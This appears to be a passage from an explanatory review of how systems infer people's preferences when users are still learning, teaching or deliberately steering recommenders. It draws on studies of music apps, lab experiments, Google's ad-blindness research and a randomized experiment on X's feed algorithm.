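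On a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, an observer with no information gives the true one a probability of 4%. After watching a learner make 181 attempts, an observer who wrongly assumed that the learner's behavior was fixed gave it a probability barely above that. The early attempts misled this observer most. Getting the details of learning wrong did less harm than ignoring learning. When the learner's main parameter was 0.5, observers who assumed any value from 0 to 0.8 still gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%.

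Giles and Chan also found that a learner can reveal more than an expert. If two buttons each give an apple or a banana with even odds, someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either button, so her presses reveal nothing about her taste in fruit. But a learner who presses the left button, gets an apple and then favors that button probably likes apples. Watching a learner can also distinguish reward functions that differ only by reward shaping. Giles and Chan built four reward functions that lead to identical behavior in a person who has finished learning. An observer who watched a learner with fairly reliable choices became almost certain of the right one.

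This is the strongest argument for watching people from their first day with a system. But the simulated observer knew that the learner's estimates started at zero and knew the rule she used to revise them, and the rewards never changed. With real people, the observer would have to guess the rule. If it had a good model of learning but no model of changing tastes, it would see a listener grow tired of folk music and infer that the songs had turned out worse than she expected.

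Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can guarantee without knowing the agent's learning rule. In one example, a service suggests movies to someone who is still working out which ones she likes. The learner sees the reward of each action she takes. The observer, whom they call the predictor, sees only the actions and must estimate the reward function at every step.

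They study two kinds of learner. The first is a no-regret learner. Her regret after T steps is the total reward she would have received from always taking the best single action, minus what she actually received:

Regret(T) = max over a of Σ R\*(a) − Σ R\*(a_t)

Here R\* is her true reward function and a_t is her action at step t. She is no-regret if this total grows more slowly than T, so her average loss per step shrinks toward zero. She may learn in any way that achieves this.

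For this learner, a simple predictor can find the best action. At each step it assigns a reward of 1 to her last action and 0 to all others. Acting on that estimate means copying her one step late, so if rewards run from 0 to 1, the predictor's total loss exceeds hers by at most 1. When there are several states, the predictor copies her last action in each state, and the excess is at most the number of states.

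A predictor can't learn the size of her rewards from her actions, however long it watches. If she only ever plays jazz, for example, she may be indifferent to folk or unable to stand it. Suppose she always takes the first action. She has no regret if that action is worth 1 and the others nothing, and the same is true if all the actions are worth the same amount. Any estimate must be far from at least one of these reward functions, and she never does anything else that could correct it. The total error therefore grows in proportion to time, whatever method the predictor uses.

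The no-regret assumption also excludes one of the people this problem is about, the listener who gave up on folk after a run of dull covers. If the suggestions have since improved and folk would now please her most, she loses a little every day, and her total regret grows in proportion to time. Assuming she has no regret in the long run means assuming she eventually gives folk another chance.

The second learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using her current estimate of the reward, and her estimates approach the truth quickly enough that their total error grows more slowly than T. She sometimes takes inferior actions, but takes the worse ones less often, so her behavior reveals information about how much the rewards differ. The predictor counts how often she has taken each action, takes the logarithm of each share, and divides by β to estimate the reward up to a constant. This requires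 knowing β.

Averaging over the whole record works because the person's early mistakes make up a shrinking share of it. If her total error over T steps grows like √T, the predictor's grows only slightly faster, like √(T log T), so its average error per step goes to zero. Most of the error bound comes from the randomness of her choices rather than how slowly she learns. The bound is weak for actions she rarely takes.

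A third aim, between knowing the best action and knowing every magnitude, is to predict her choice probabilities. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general for the no-regret learner. For the Boltzmann learner, they conjecture that some method keeps the total error to about β√(|A|·T), where |A| is the number of actions, and that a similar limit holds when there are several states. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. A proof would also show that a predictor can reliably find this learner's best action, since they show that predicting the probabilities this well implies finding the best action.

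All of this assumes that R\* stays the same, and the averaging method can give a wrong answer when it doesn't. Suppose the folk listener knew her own taste perfectly from the start, played 73% of folk songs for six months, then lost the taste and played 50% for the next six. Her average is about 62%, which the method converts into log-odds of 0.47. Her value was 1 in the first six months and 0 in the next six, so the estimate matches neither. The predictor cannot detect the change from the log, because her choices depend only on her current estimate of the reward. However long anyone watches, she can make the same choices whether she is still learning about a fixed reward or has perfect knowledge of a changing one.

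### Estimating beliefs and preferences together

Another approach is to include false beliefs in the model and estimate them along with preferences. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for a simulated person walking across a small town to lunch. Given her route, the program computes the probability of many combinations of preferences, beliefs about which restaurants are open, and degrees of impatience. In one case she takes a long way round to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a donut shop that would tempt her, or she may have been heading for a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open.

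The program kept both explanations, and so did people. When Evans and colleagues asked 40 volunteers to explain the detour in their own words, the three most common kinds of explanation were also the program's top three. In another test, the person ate at the donut shop twice and at the cafe once. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe, treating the donut visits as lapses, and 54% of the volunteers agreed. A program that didn't model temptation would have inferred that she preferred donuts. But the walker was simulated, so her true preferences were whatever the designer chose, and agreement with volunteers shows only that the program's inferences resemble people's. The program also held her preferences constant across the three lunches, so it could not represent the possibility that she had gone off donuts by the third.

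Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, separate beliefs from preferences by estimating beliefs first. They give people tasks with a known goal, so that any odd action reveals a mistaken belief about what the controls do. They then use the estimated beliefs to infer what people want in tasks where the goal is unknown. The first step needs several tasks with different goals, because an observer who sees only one task can explain any action by supposing that the person expected it to lead straight to the goal. In a study of 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, the estimated beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did.

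A music app could borrow the idea by asking a listener to get it to play one particular song, and watching which buttons she tries. Reddy and colleagues assume that people's beliefs have stopped changing, so their method suits people who have some practice with a system but still find it awkward, not people in their first month with it. They also note that the method could in principle work without known goals, but that in practice it then usually fails to find the right beliefs.

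Research on people who work alongside robots allows for changes in the person's behavior. Stefanos Nikolaidis and colleagues modeled a person and a robot carrying a table through a door, each with a preferred way of turning it. When they disagree, the person switches to the robot's way with a certain probability, which the model treats as a fixed trait called adaptability. The model predicts how likely the person is to switch, but not why. The person may have seen that the robot's way is better, given in to get the job done, or come to like the robot's way.

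A later model, from Nikolaidis and colleagues in 2017, addresses why a person's behavior changes. The person starts with a wrong idea of what the robot can do and revises it as she sees the results. Formally, she maximizes a reward function that changes at random over time. These changes represent her growing knowledge of the robot, while the team's actual payoff stays the same. The same equations would describe someone whose goals were shifting. Nikolaidis and colleagues interpret the changes as changes in belief because they set the task and knew its payoff. With a music app, there is no known payoff to check.

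### The shape of a change over time

If the models can't settle the matter, the timing of a change may help. Learning from experience tends to be quick at first and then slow. In Giles and Chan's simulations, the tenth experience of an action moves the learner's estimate a tenth of the way toward the latest result, and the hundredth moves it a hundredth of the way. A strategic response, however, can be sudden. Suppose the app announces on a Monday that a single play will now count for much more, and by Tuesday thousands of listeners are skipping folk. Steering is the more likely explanation, because they have heard hardly any new songs since the announcement and so many people are unlikely to lose the same taste overnight.

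Each of these patterns has other possible causes. People who were never told the rule may discover it bit by bit, so their steering grows gradually, like any other learning. Boredom can set in quickly and then level off. Values can change abruptly, as with Dietrich and List's diner after an attack of gallstones. Even the response to the Monday announcement could have another cause, because some listeners may resent being watched so closely and care less for the whole service from then on.

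A period when the play rate stays steady is no easier to interpret. The listener may have learned all there is to learn, or she may have stopped experimenting. Someone who skips every folk song gets no further evidence about folk songs, so a false belief about them can keep her play rate steady for years.

Averages across people can hide whether each person changed suddenly or gradually. Suppose 100 listeners each drop from 73% to 50% in a single day, with a different listener dropping each day for 100 days. The company's chart of the average would show a steady decline, even though no listener changed gradually.

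## Do people act differently because a system is learning from them?

The timing of a change in behavior rarely reveals its cause. An experimenter can learn more by changing one possible cause and keeping the others fixed. If people behave differently as soon as they hear that a system is learning from them, while the songs, buttons and their tastes stay the same, then at least some of their behavior is strategic adaptation.

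*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal test for whether people act differently because a system is learning from them. In its model, a naive user responds to each suggestion z with the behavior b that has the highest utility U(z, b), ignoring any effect on later suggestions. A strategic user plans over all T suggestions, knowing that an algorithm A will choose later ones partly from what she does now. Only a strategic user's behavior can therefore depend on what she believes about A or T. If an experimenter changes either belief, keeps everything else equal, and sees behavior change, the user is acting strategically.

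The test doesn't require knowing anyone's U, because random assignment gives each group similar tastes on average. In the rule for the folk listener's play rate, the experimenter changes g, the value the listener places on the later effects of playing a song, and leaves v and m unchanged.

### Ten minutes with a music player

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online. They excluded 28 who had technical problems, 50 who failed attention checks and 15 whose behavior was extreme, which left 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions on a music player built for the study, with buttons to like, dislike, skip or restart a song. The player drew songs at random for everyone from a bank of 196 hits in 16 genres, so nobody's clicks affected which song came next. On a real app, people who click differently soon hear different songs, which gives them another reason to behave differently.

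The groups differed only in their instructions. At the start, some people read that the study was testing a music-discovery algorithm that would learn their preferences and recommend songs to them at the end. The others read that the study aimed to learn what music the general population likes. Before the second session, some people under each incentive read that the algorithm now gave more weight to likes and dislikes, some read that it now gave more weight to listening time, and the rest received no information. This made six groups.

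| Comparison | Outcome in the second session | Difference | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Likes count" against no description | Songs liked or disliked | +2.9 | 0.7 |
| "Listening time counts" against no description | Songs liked or disliked | −3.0 | 0.7 |
| Promise of recommendations against none | Songs liked or disliked | +3.6 | 0.7 |
| Promise of recommendations against none | Skips within five seconds | +3.0 | 1.0 |
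| Promise of recommendations against none | Other clicks, such as pause | +6.9 | 2.6 |
| Promise of recommendations against none | Listening time per song (log scale) | −0.27 | 0.08 |

People rated an average of 11.7 songs if they had read that likes count, and 6.4 if they had read that listening time counts. People who expected recommendations spent about a quarter less time on a typical song (last row of the table). An app that measured enjoyment by listening time would score them as enjoying the music less, although everyone's songs came from the same random draw.

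The promise of recommendations made active people more active. Among those who expected recommendations, 17% rated more than 20 songs, compared with 6% of the rest, but the share who rated one song or none hardly differed. The descriptions did change that share. It was 4% among people who read that likes count, 15% among those who read no description, and 23% among those who read that listening time counts.

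The evidence on listening time is weaker. Someone who thinks the algorithm tracks listening time has a reason to linger on favorites and skip other songs quickly, which would make her listening times vary more. Cen and colleagues saw a difference in that direction, but it was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

### Strategy or obedience?

The participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call an experimenter demand effect. Someone who reads that the algorithm pays attention to likes could take this as a request for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people also changed behavior that the instructions never mentioned. The description about listening time reduced likes without mentioning them, and people changed how they used the pause button, which no description mentioned. Each person also saw only one version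 of the incentive, so it was hard to guess what the researchers were comparing.

This reply is persuasive for the promise of recommendations but less so for the descriptions, because people who are watching how long they listen may press fewer buttons simply because they are distracted. Cen and colleagues also point out that the promise added 5.6 quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 among older people. But the two age groups might also differ in how they try to please a researcher.

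A bigger difficulty is that the two treatments did not reinforce each other. A purely self-interested listener should care how the algorithm learns only if it will later choose songs for her, so the descriptions should have affected only people who expected recommendations. On the log scale that Cen and colleagues used for counts, reading that the algorithm learns from likes raised ratings by 0.24 on average. If that effect came entirely from people who expected recommendations, it would have been 0.48 for them and zero for the rest. The estimated gap was −0.03 (standard error 0.19). For the description about listening time, the predicted gap was −0.78 and the estimate was −0.05 (standard error 0.20). The study was too small to rule out a modest interaction, but these estimates are hard to reconcile with pure self-interest.

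Cen and colleagues suggest that people already believe likes are the best way to influence an algorithm, so the promise of recommendations leads them to press like more often whatever description they read. This could explain why the descriptions had no larger effect on people who expected recommendations than on people who expected none, but not why they affected the second group at all. Those people may have been following habits from services like Spotify, where steering the algorithm is useful, complying with the instructions, or trying to give the researchers useful data. The effect of promising recommendations is therefore better evidence of strategic behavior than the effect of the descriptions.

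Even so, the promise changed more than the time horizon. People who expect to judge an algorithm's recommendations may listen more critically from the start, without any plan to influence it. The promise added 4.7 ratings among people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 among the others, a difference of 3.1 with a standard error of 1.5. This imprecise result favors strategy over more critical listening because frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations, though they may also just be more comfortable with the buttons.

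The results make it likely that a few sentences about a learning system can make people behave strategically, even when the system itself doesn't change. The experiment can't show what people "really" liked, because none of the six groups provides a measure of taste free of instructions and habits, and the researchers did not try to estimate U. It also wasn't designed to detect changes in values, which ten minutes of random songs were unlikely to produce.

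### Teaching a system at one's own expense

People also try to influence systems for the sake of others. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, asked 100 users of recommendation platforms whether they had ever engaged with content, or avoided it, to affect what other people see, and 32 said they had. Some users do this to promote creators whom they believe the algorithm suppresses. Such a person would respond to information about how an algorithm learns even if she expected no recommendations herself. Participants in the music experiment showed this same pattern, which self-interest could not explain.

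*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) tested whether people play the ultimatum game differently when they think their decisions will train an AI to play it. In the game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. Each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants, with payouts from $1 to $6, according to WashU, the researchers' university. People who thought they were training the AI were more likely to reject unfair offers, even when it cost them money. A value learner that took their choices at face value would overestimate how much they care about fairness when nobody is learning from them.

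The participants continued to behave this way after they heard that their decisions no longer trained the AI, so their later behavior must have had a cause other than trying to teach it. It may have been a habit. Or spending time standing up for fairness may have made them care more about it, in which case a strategy had changed their values.

This complicates the obvious test for strategy, which is to switch off the learning, tell people, and see whether they go back to their old behavior. If the folk listener has skipped banjo songs for a year to avoid a flood of them, she may keep skipping them after the app stops reacting to single plays. The test would correctly show that she no longer skips them to influence the app, but the result could be misread as showing that she never did.

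### When demonstrations are lessons

People often perform a task differently when they want a learner to understand it than when they just want to finish it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied what happens when a robot mistakes one kind of behavior for the other. They call people literal if they only pursue the goal, and pedagogic if they choose actions to inform the learner.

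In one example, a robot watches someone walk to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. It already knows that the pavement is allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal person is equally likely to take either route, but a pedagogic person always walks on the grass to show the robot that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees her take the pavement. If it assumes she is literal, it concludes that grass is forbidden with probability 2/3. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain that grass is forbidden, because she would otherwise have walked on it. A robot that wrongly assumes she is literal therefore learns too little from her, while one that wrongly assumes she is teaching can become certain of something false.

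Milli and Dragan prove that the second mistake is never the better one to make. Let H₀ be the literal person, H₁ the pedagogic person, and R₀ and R₁ the robots that respond best to each. U is now a payoff that the person and the robot share. Then:

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because, by the proof's definition of teaching, a person who teaches a literal robot does at least as well as one who doesn't. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. So a literal robot with a teacher (second in the ranking) does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person (last).

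They then tested the ranking on data from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues, in which 60 people walked across a grid to a goal worth 10 points. Each of the three tile colors was either safe or deducted 2 points per step. One group was paid only for their own walk. The other group, the teachers, was also paid for whatever a second person scored after watching them. The teachers were more likely to visit several safe colors and to loop over safe tiles repeatedly. An observer who didn't know they were teaching might have concluded that they liked looping for its own sake.

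As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with teachers. But even when people were trying to teach, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that only 70% of the people trying to teach fit the teaching model better than the literal one. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mix, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the whole result, so real teachers must also have differed from the model in other ways.

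Milli and Dragan show that a natural remedy, a model that predicts people's behavior better, can be worse at inferring what people want. In a version of their example adapted to music, an app observes nine songs, three played by people who love folk and six by people who dislike it. The folk lovers finish two songs and stop one halfway. The others stop two halfway and skip four. Model A predicts all these proportions correctly. Model B differs only in wrongly predicting that people who dislike folk stop halfway two-thirds of the time. If both models assume at the start that the two kinds of listener are equally common, then for a song stopped halfway, A gives even odds on which kind of listener it was, while B gives two-to-one odds that it was someone who dislikes folk. B is closer to the truth, because people who dislike folk played two of the three songs that were stopped halfway. Its mistake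 about behavior happens to offset the mistaken assumption that both kinds of listener are equally common.

These results support interpreting people's behavior literally when it is unclear whether they are teaching. But they apply when the person and the machine have the same goal, and a music app may be designed to get people to listen more than they want to. The teachers in the experiment were also trying to make their knowledge easy to infer. The folk listener's strategic skips hide her taste, so a system that interprets them literally will conclude that she dislikes songs she likes.

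### Praise that depends on the learner

People also adjust their feedback to how well the learner is doing. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people trained a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. They gave feedback on each step, from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). In the first two rounds, some people saw a dog that walked straight through the green squares, others saw one that took a safe but roundabout path, and others saw one that took the shortest safe path. In the third round, every dog took the roundabout path.

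The first step of that last round was the same for everyone, but feedback on it averaged +9.8 from people whose dog had been bad, −18.3 from those whose dog had been alright, and −10.8 from those whose dog had been good. The last two averages did not differ significantly from each other, but both differed from the first. Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because of fatigue. Fatigue can't explain these differences, because everyone had trained for the same number of rounds.

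MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. The formal version is the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the value of taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the value of the learner's usual behavior from that state. Suppose the green route is worth 0, the roundabout path 5 and the shortest safe path 10. Taking the roundabout path then has an advantage of +5 for a dog that usually crosses the green squares and −5 for a dog that usually takes the shortest path. The formula gets both signs right, but it predicts zero for a dog that always took the roundabout path, and people punished that dog. They may have been impatient with its lack of progress.

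The formula also predicts that praise will fade as the learner improves, because an action that has become routine no longer has an advantage over the learner's usual behavior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) describes the same pattern, in which trainers gradually stop praising behavior that the learner has mastered. A system that treats praise as a direct measure of value will mistake this for a drop in value. Suppose a listener gives a thumbs-up to every good folk suggestion in March but has stopped by June, because by then the app's folk suggestions are always good. The app would infer that the listener likes folk less and might start suggesting something else. MacGlashan and colleagues give an example from robot training in which an earlier algorithm, TAMER, can unlearn a behavior for this reason.

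"Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback" introduces COACH, an algorithm that treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's current behavior, and uses it to teach a physical robot five behaviors. COACH can work whatever people's reasons are for giving feedback this way. Someone training a virtual dog may withhold praise deliberately, to push the dog toward the shortest path, or she may be less pleased by a step she expected. The first is strategic adaptation, while in the second her expectations have changed and she isn't trying to teach anything. The paper's virtual dog experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

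### How common is it outside the laboratory?

After the music experiment, Cen and colleagues asked people whether they had changed how they interacted with songs from one session to the next, and 53% answered "probably" or "definitely." This figure could be too high, because some people may only have been getting used to the player. It could also be too low, because people can apparently adapt to an algorithm without noticing. Those who did not report a change still rated 2.1 more songs (standard error 1.0) when they read that likes count, and 3.4 fewer (standard error 1.1) when they read that listening time counts.

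Cen and colleagues asked participants an open-ended question about whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it in ordinary life. One participant had given a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, because they love the band and wanted more punk. Others said they withheld likes to avoid a flood of similar songs, or used private browsing to protect their profiles. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten sessions. On average, it classified 47% as clearly strategic, 28% as not strategic and the rest as unclear. The clearly strategic share had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across sessions, so the estimate is rough. The question also gave examples of strategic behavior, which may have encouraged people to report it.

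*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports similar numbers from a later survey of 591 people about TikTok and Netflix. Among those who answered about each service, 53% for TikTok and 54% for Netflix said they used the thumbs buttons to get more or less of some kind of content. When they saw something they didn't want to see again, 51% on TikTok and 31% on Netflix said they scrolled past it faster than they otherwise would or changed how they treated other content. The researchers put the same questions to "digital twins," language models that each imitated one participant based on that person's earlier answers to over 500 questions. The twins greatly overstated how common this behavior is, with 99.5% answering that they used the Netflix thumbs to influence recommendations, so a company can't rely on simulated users of this kind to find out how often real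 users do this.

Some people may want to steer a system but find that it isn't worth the effort. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, models a user who decides sensibly whether to start listening but then listens on impulse. Suppose distracting songs keep her for 40 minutes and the calm songs she prefers for work keep her for 20. An algorithm that maximizes listening time will offer calm songs only if she turns down the distracting ones more than half the time. Each time she refuses, she gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that users who plan far enough ahead steer the algorithm, while the others end up following it. Two listeners with the same values and the same beliefs about the app can therefore behave differently because one is more patient. An easy way to signal disinterest, such as an extra button,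 reduces how far ahead users must plan to steer the algorithm.

Surveys can suggest how many people steer, but not how much of a shift in behavior their steering caused. Measuring that would require knowing what the same people would have done if they had believed the system wasn't learning from them. The experiments with music, money and virtual dogs changed that belief, or the learner's apparent skill, over short sessions. None of them followed people for months or used a chatbot that remembers past conversations. Someone who avoids a topic so that such a chatbot won't keep bringing it up has the same motive as the folk listener. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) use a game-theoretic model to show that data from strategic users under one algorithm can mislead a platform about what they would do under another. Likes might even rise after an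 update because people dislike the new suggestions and press the like button more often to change them.

A large field experiment found a lasting shift in behavior without evidence of steering. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted clips of celebrities urging viewers to sleep. Late-night use instead rose by 14.75% among the users it targeted, and total use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos, learned this from their response to the campaign, and kept serving more. In this explanation, viewers already wanted such videos, but watching them may also have created some of the demand, and the behavior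 would look the same. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of people's beliefs about the algorithm, because the platform randomly assigned only the campaign, and by the following week the two groups were watching different feeds.

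## What does a control group without the adaptive system show?

To learn how an adaptive system affects people, a company can withhold it from a randomly chosen group, called a holdout group, and compare them with the people who use it. Suppose the music company gives a few thousand new listeners a player that picks songs at random and learns nothing, while everyone else gets the app. A year later, the holdout group plays 73% of the folk songs it hears, and the app's users play 50%.

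The app was assigned at random, so the two groups began with similar tastes, and any new fashion in music would have reached both. The app must therefore have caused the difference of 23 percentage points. But comparing 50% with 73% can't show whether the app made its users tire of folk, suggested so many dull covers that they stopped expecting good songs, or reacted so strongly to single plays that they began skipping songs to limit its reaction.

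Companies mostly want to know the total effect. As Collis explains in *The consumer welfare effects of online ads*, platforms such as Facebook run thousands of experiments a day and exclude a holdout group from all of them to measure their combined longer-term effect. The total is enough to decide whether to keep the app, but deciding how to repair it also requires knowing how the app caused the drop.

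### Different pasts, same setting

The two groups differ in their experience over the past year and in what they are using today. An experimenter can separate the effects of these two differences by moving half of each group to the other setting. In the table, "learning on" is the ordinary app, and "learning off" is a version that plays everyone the same folk songs and shows a truthful notice that nothing they do will affect later songs.

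| Why the app's users play less folk | App before, learning on now | App before, learning off now | Holdout before, learning on now | Holdout before, learning off now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They skip to prevent floods | 50% | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| They lost their taste for folk | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| They expect dull covers | 50% | 50% | 73% | 73% |

Strategic listeners respond to their current setting, whereas the others are still influenced by the past year. The table assumes that everyone believes the announcement and that newcomers to the app immediately understand how it reacts to a play. But newcomers might take weeks to discover the floods, so the two learning-off columns give the cleaner comparison.

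The test can also measure how much strategy contributes when values and beliefs have changed too. In the earlier calculation, one listener's values, beliefs and strategy had all shifted (v = 1.6, m = 0.25, g = −0.4), which lowered her log-odds from 1 to 0. Turning learning off removes g and leaves log-odds of 0.4, so she plays 60% of folk songs. Strategy therefore accounts for 0.4 of the drop, and beliefs and values together for the other 0.6.

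Even when everything works, changed beliefs and changed values look the same. Extending the test may help a little. A listener who expected dull covers still plays half the songs, finds them better than she expected and may gradually return toward 73%. But listening can also restore a lost taste, so a slow recovery doesn't prove that only her beliefs had changed. Questions designed to separate beliefs from values work better for this.

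The wording of the announcement must also change only what people expect their choices to do. If the company says that a new player has replaced the old recommender, listeners who had given up on the recommender may give the songs another chance, and their return to 73% would look as if they had stopped steering.

### How Google measured what users had learned

Google's search-ads group developed a version of this design to measure "ads blindness," in which people gradually stop paying attention to ads, and its opposite, "ads sightedness" (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015, *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*). Simply running an experiment for several months did not work, because showing more ads has an immediate effect on clicks that is much larger than any gradual change in the users and that varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold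 and colleagues found it practically impossible to correct for this variation with a statistical model.

Instead, they added a "post-period" to the experiment, giving both groups identical ads for a while after the treatment ended. Engineers normally compare identically treated groups to check for faults in the experimental setup. Here, any difference between the groups had to come from what each group had seen before.

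A post-period can show how users changed only after the treatment ends, so the team added a second comparison. Google tracked users by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. One group of cookies received the treatment for the whole experiment. Each day, Google also drew a new random sample from a large pool that normally saw the ordinary ads, and gave it the treatment for that day only. Both groups saw the same kind of ads that day, but only the first group had seen them for weeks. The daily difference between the groups showed how the users were changing.

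Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click approached a new steady level along a curve that was roughly exponential:

change after t days = final change × (1 − e^(−k·t))

The learning rate k was about the same for all ten, so early measurements can help forecast the eventual change. For example, if half the change happened in the first 30 days, a 1% drop in clicking by then would imply an eventual 2% drop. The typical study lasted about three months. Partly because of this research, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

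The lasting change could have been in people's beliefs, habits or values. The abstract of *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), the paper behind these results, describes a change in people's "inherent propensity" to click, which might suggest a change in values. But the paper also reports that the change depends on the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. Belief change explains this well, because people who have seen many useless ads have reason to expect more of them. Habit is also possible, since someone who has learned to skip the top of the page without reading it will not notice when the ads improve.

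A music company that copied Google's design exactly would fail to detect steering. Google showed both groups the same ads in the test period but had no need to tell them whether the system was learning from their clicks. A folk listener would assume the app was still learning and keep skipping, so her strategy would look like a lasting change in her. To detect steering, the company has to make sure both groups hear the same music and have the same beliefs about what their choices will do.

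The first of these is harder than it sounds for a personalized system. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that users' learning is only one reason a treatment's effect can change over time on an online platform. The app has spent a year building profiles of its users but has none for the holdout group. If it only stops updating the profiles, the two groups will still hear different songs, so the company would have to set the profiles aside during the test.

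### Ways the test can mislead

Because steering can become a habit, the test can support it as an explanation but can't rule it out. On the day of the test, a listener who steers automatically looks the same as one who has lost the taste. Rejecting unfair offers may have become automatic in this way for the players in Treiman and colleagues' experiments. If exposed listeners jump back to 73% while the holdout group stays where it was, steering is a good explanation. If they stay at 50%, their behavior may still have begun as steering.

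People may also doubt the announcement. Suppose all the app's users had been steering, but 40% don't believe that learning is off. The believers return to 73% and the doubters stay at 50%, for an average of 64%. The company would get the same average if everyone believed the announcement but only 60% had been steering and the rest had lost their taste for folk. It could ask people whether they believe the announcement, but the doubters may differ from the believers in other ways. A better check is to randomly assign announcements of different strength, such as a line of text for some listeners and a visible switch they control for others. If more people return to their earlier listening with the switch, disbelief was hiding some of the steering.

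Users who quit can also distort the comparison. Suppose half of the app's users still play 73% of folk songs and the other half have fallen to 27%, for an average of 50%. If half of those who fell then quit the app, the average among the remaining users rises to 58%, although nobody's behavior has changed. Comparing only active users can therefore make a lasting change look partly temporary. The company should keep track of everyone it originally assigned, including those who quit.

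The app can also influence the holdout group indirectly. Its members hear their friends' playlists, and musicians may write songs to suit the app. If this lowered the holdout group's play rate to 65%, the app's effect would appear to be 15 points instead of 23. Assigning whole towns or circles of friends to the same setting reduces the problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare.

Finally, researchers often begin a study after nearly everyone has used the system. They can recruit newcomers, but people who have avoided a popular app for years are unlikely to resemble its users. They can also compare people by the setting they had already chosen, but then past exposure to the system was not randomly assigned.

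### Switching X's feed on and off

The social network X lets users choose between a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts they follow, and an algorithmic feed, which reorders those posts and adds others. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 and paid them to stay on it. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could study the effect of turning the algorithm on for some people and off for others. A total of 4,965 people completed the final survey.

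| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility toward the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The numbers are differences, in standard deviations, from people who started on the same feed and stayed there. The two effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off is. People who switched to the algorithmic feed were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

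The experiment did not directly test whether the algorithm's effects reverse, because nobody had it switched on and then off during the study. The people who lost the algorithm had already been using it, and they were different people from those who gained it. The two groups had also picked their own starting feeds. Those who started on the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college degree and used X more for news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the data to make the groups comparable on traits like these, the asymmetry remained. They acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could still explain part of it.

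The researchers also found a way the effect could last without anyone's mind staying changed on its own. People who were given the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists. In a smaller sample, these people's chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched, a difference of 9 percentage points. The chronological feed is therefore not a neutral setting for comparing people with different histories, because it depends on the accounts they have already chosen to follow. Similarly, a listener who leaves the music app may take her playlists with her.

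People probably did not change their stated opinions to steer their feeds, because their survey answers had no effect on what they were shown. It is harder to tell whether their beliefs or their values changed. Whether prosecutors are treating Donald Trump fairly is largely a matter of fact and interpretation, so a few weeks of new posts could change a person's answer without changing what she cares about. Ranking immigration or inflation as a top priority might reflect a change in values or a new belief about how serious the problem is. The lack of any effect on partisanship suggests that deeper loyalties did not change, at least within seven weeks.

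The experiment has mild forms of some of the practical weaknesses described above. About 85% of participants said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. Participants who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out than those who did not (22.7% versus 20.9%), but the main results held up in a check for selective dropout.

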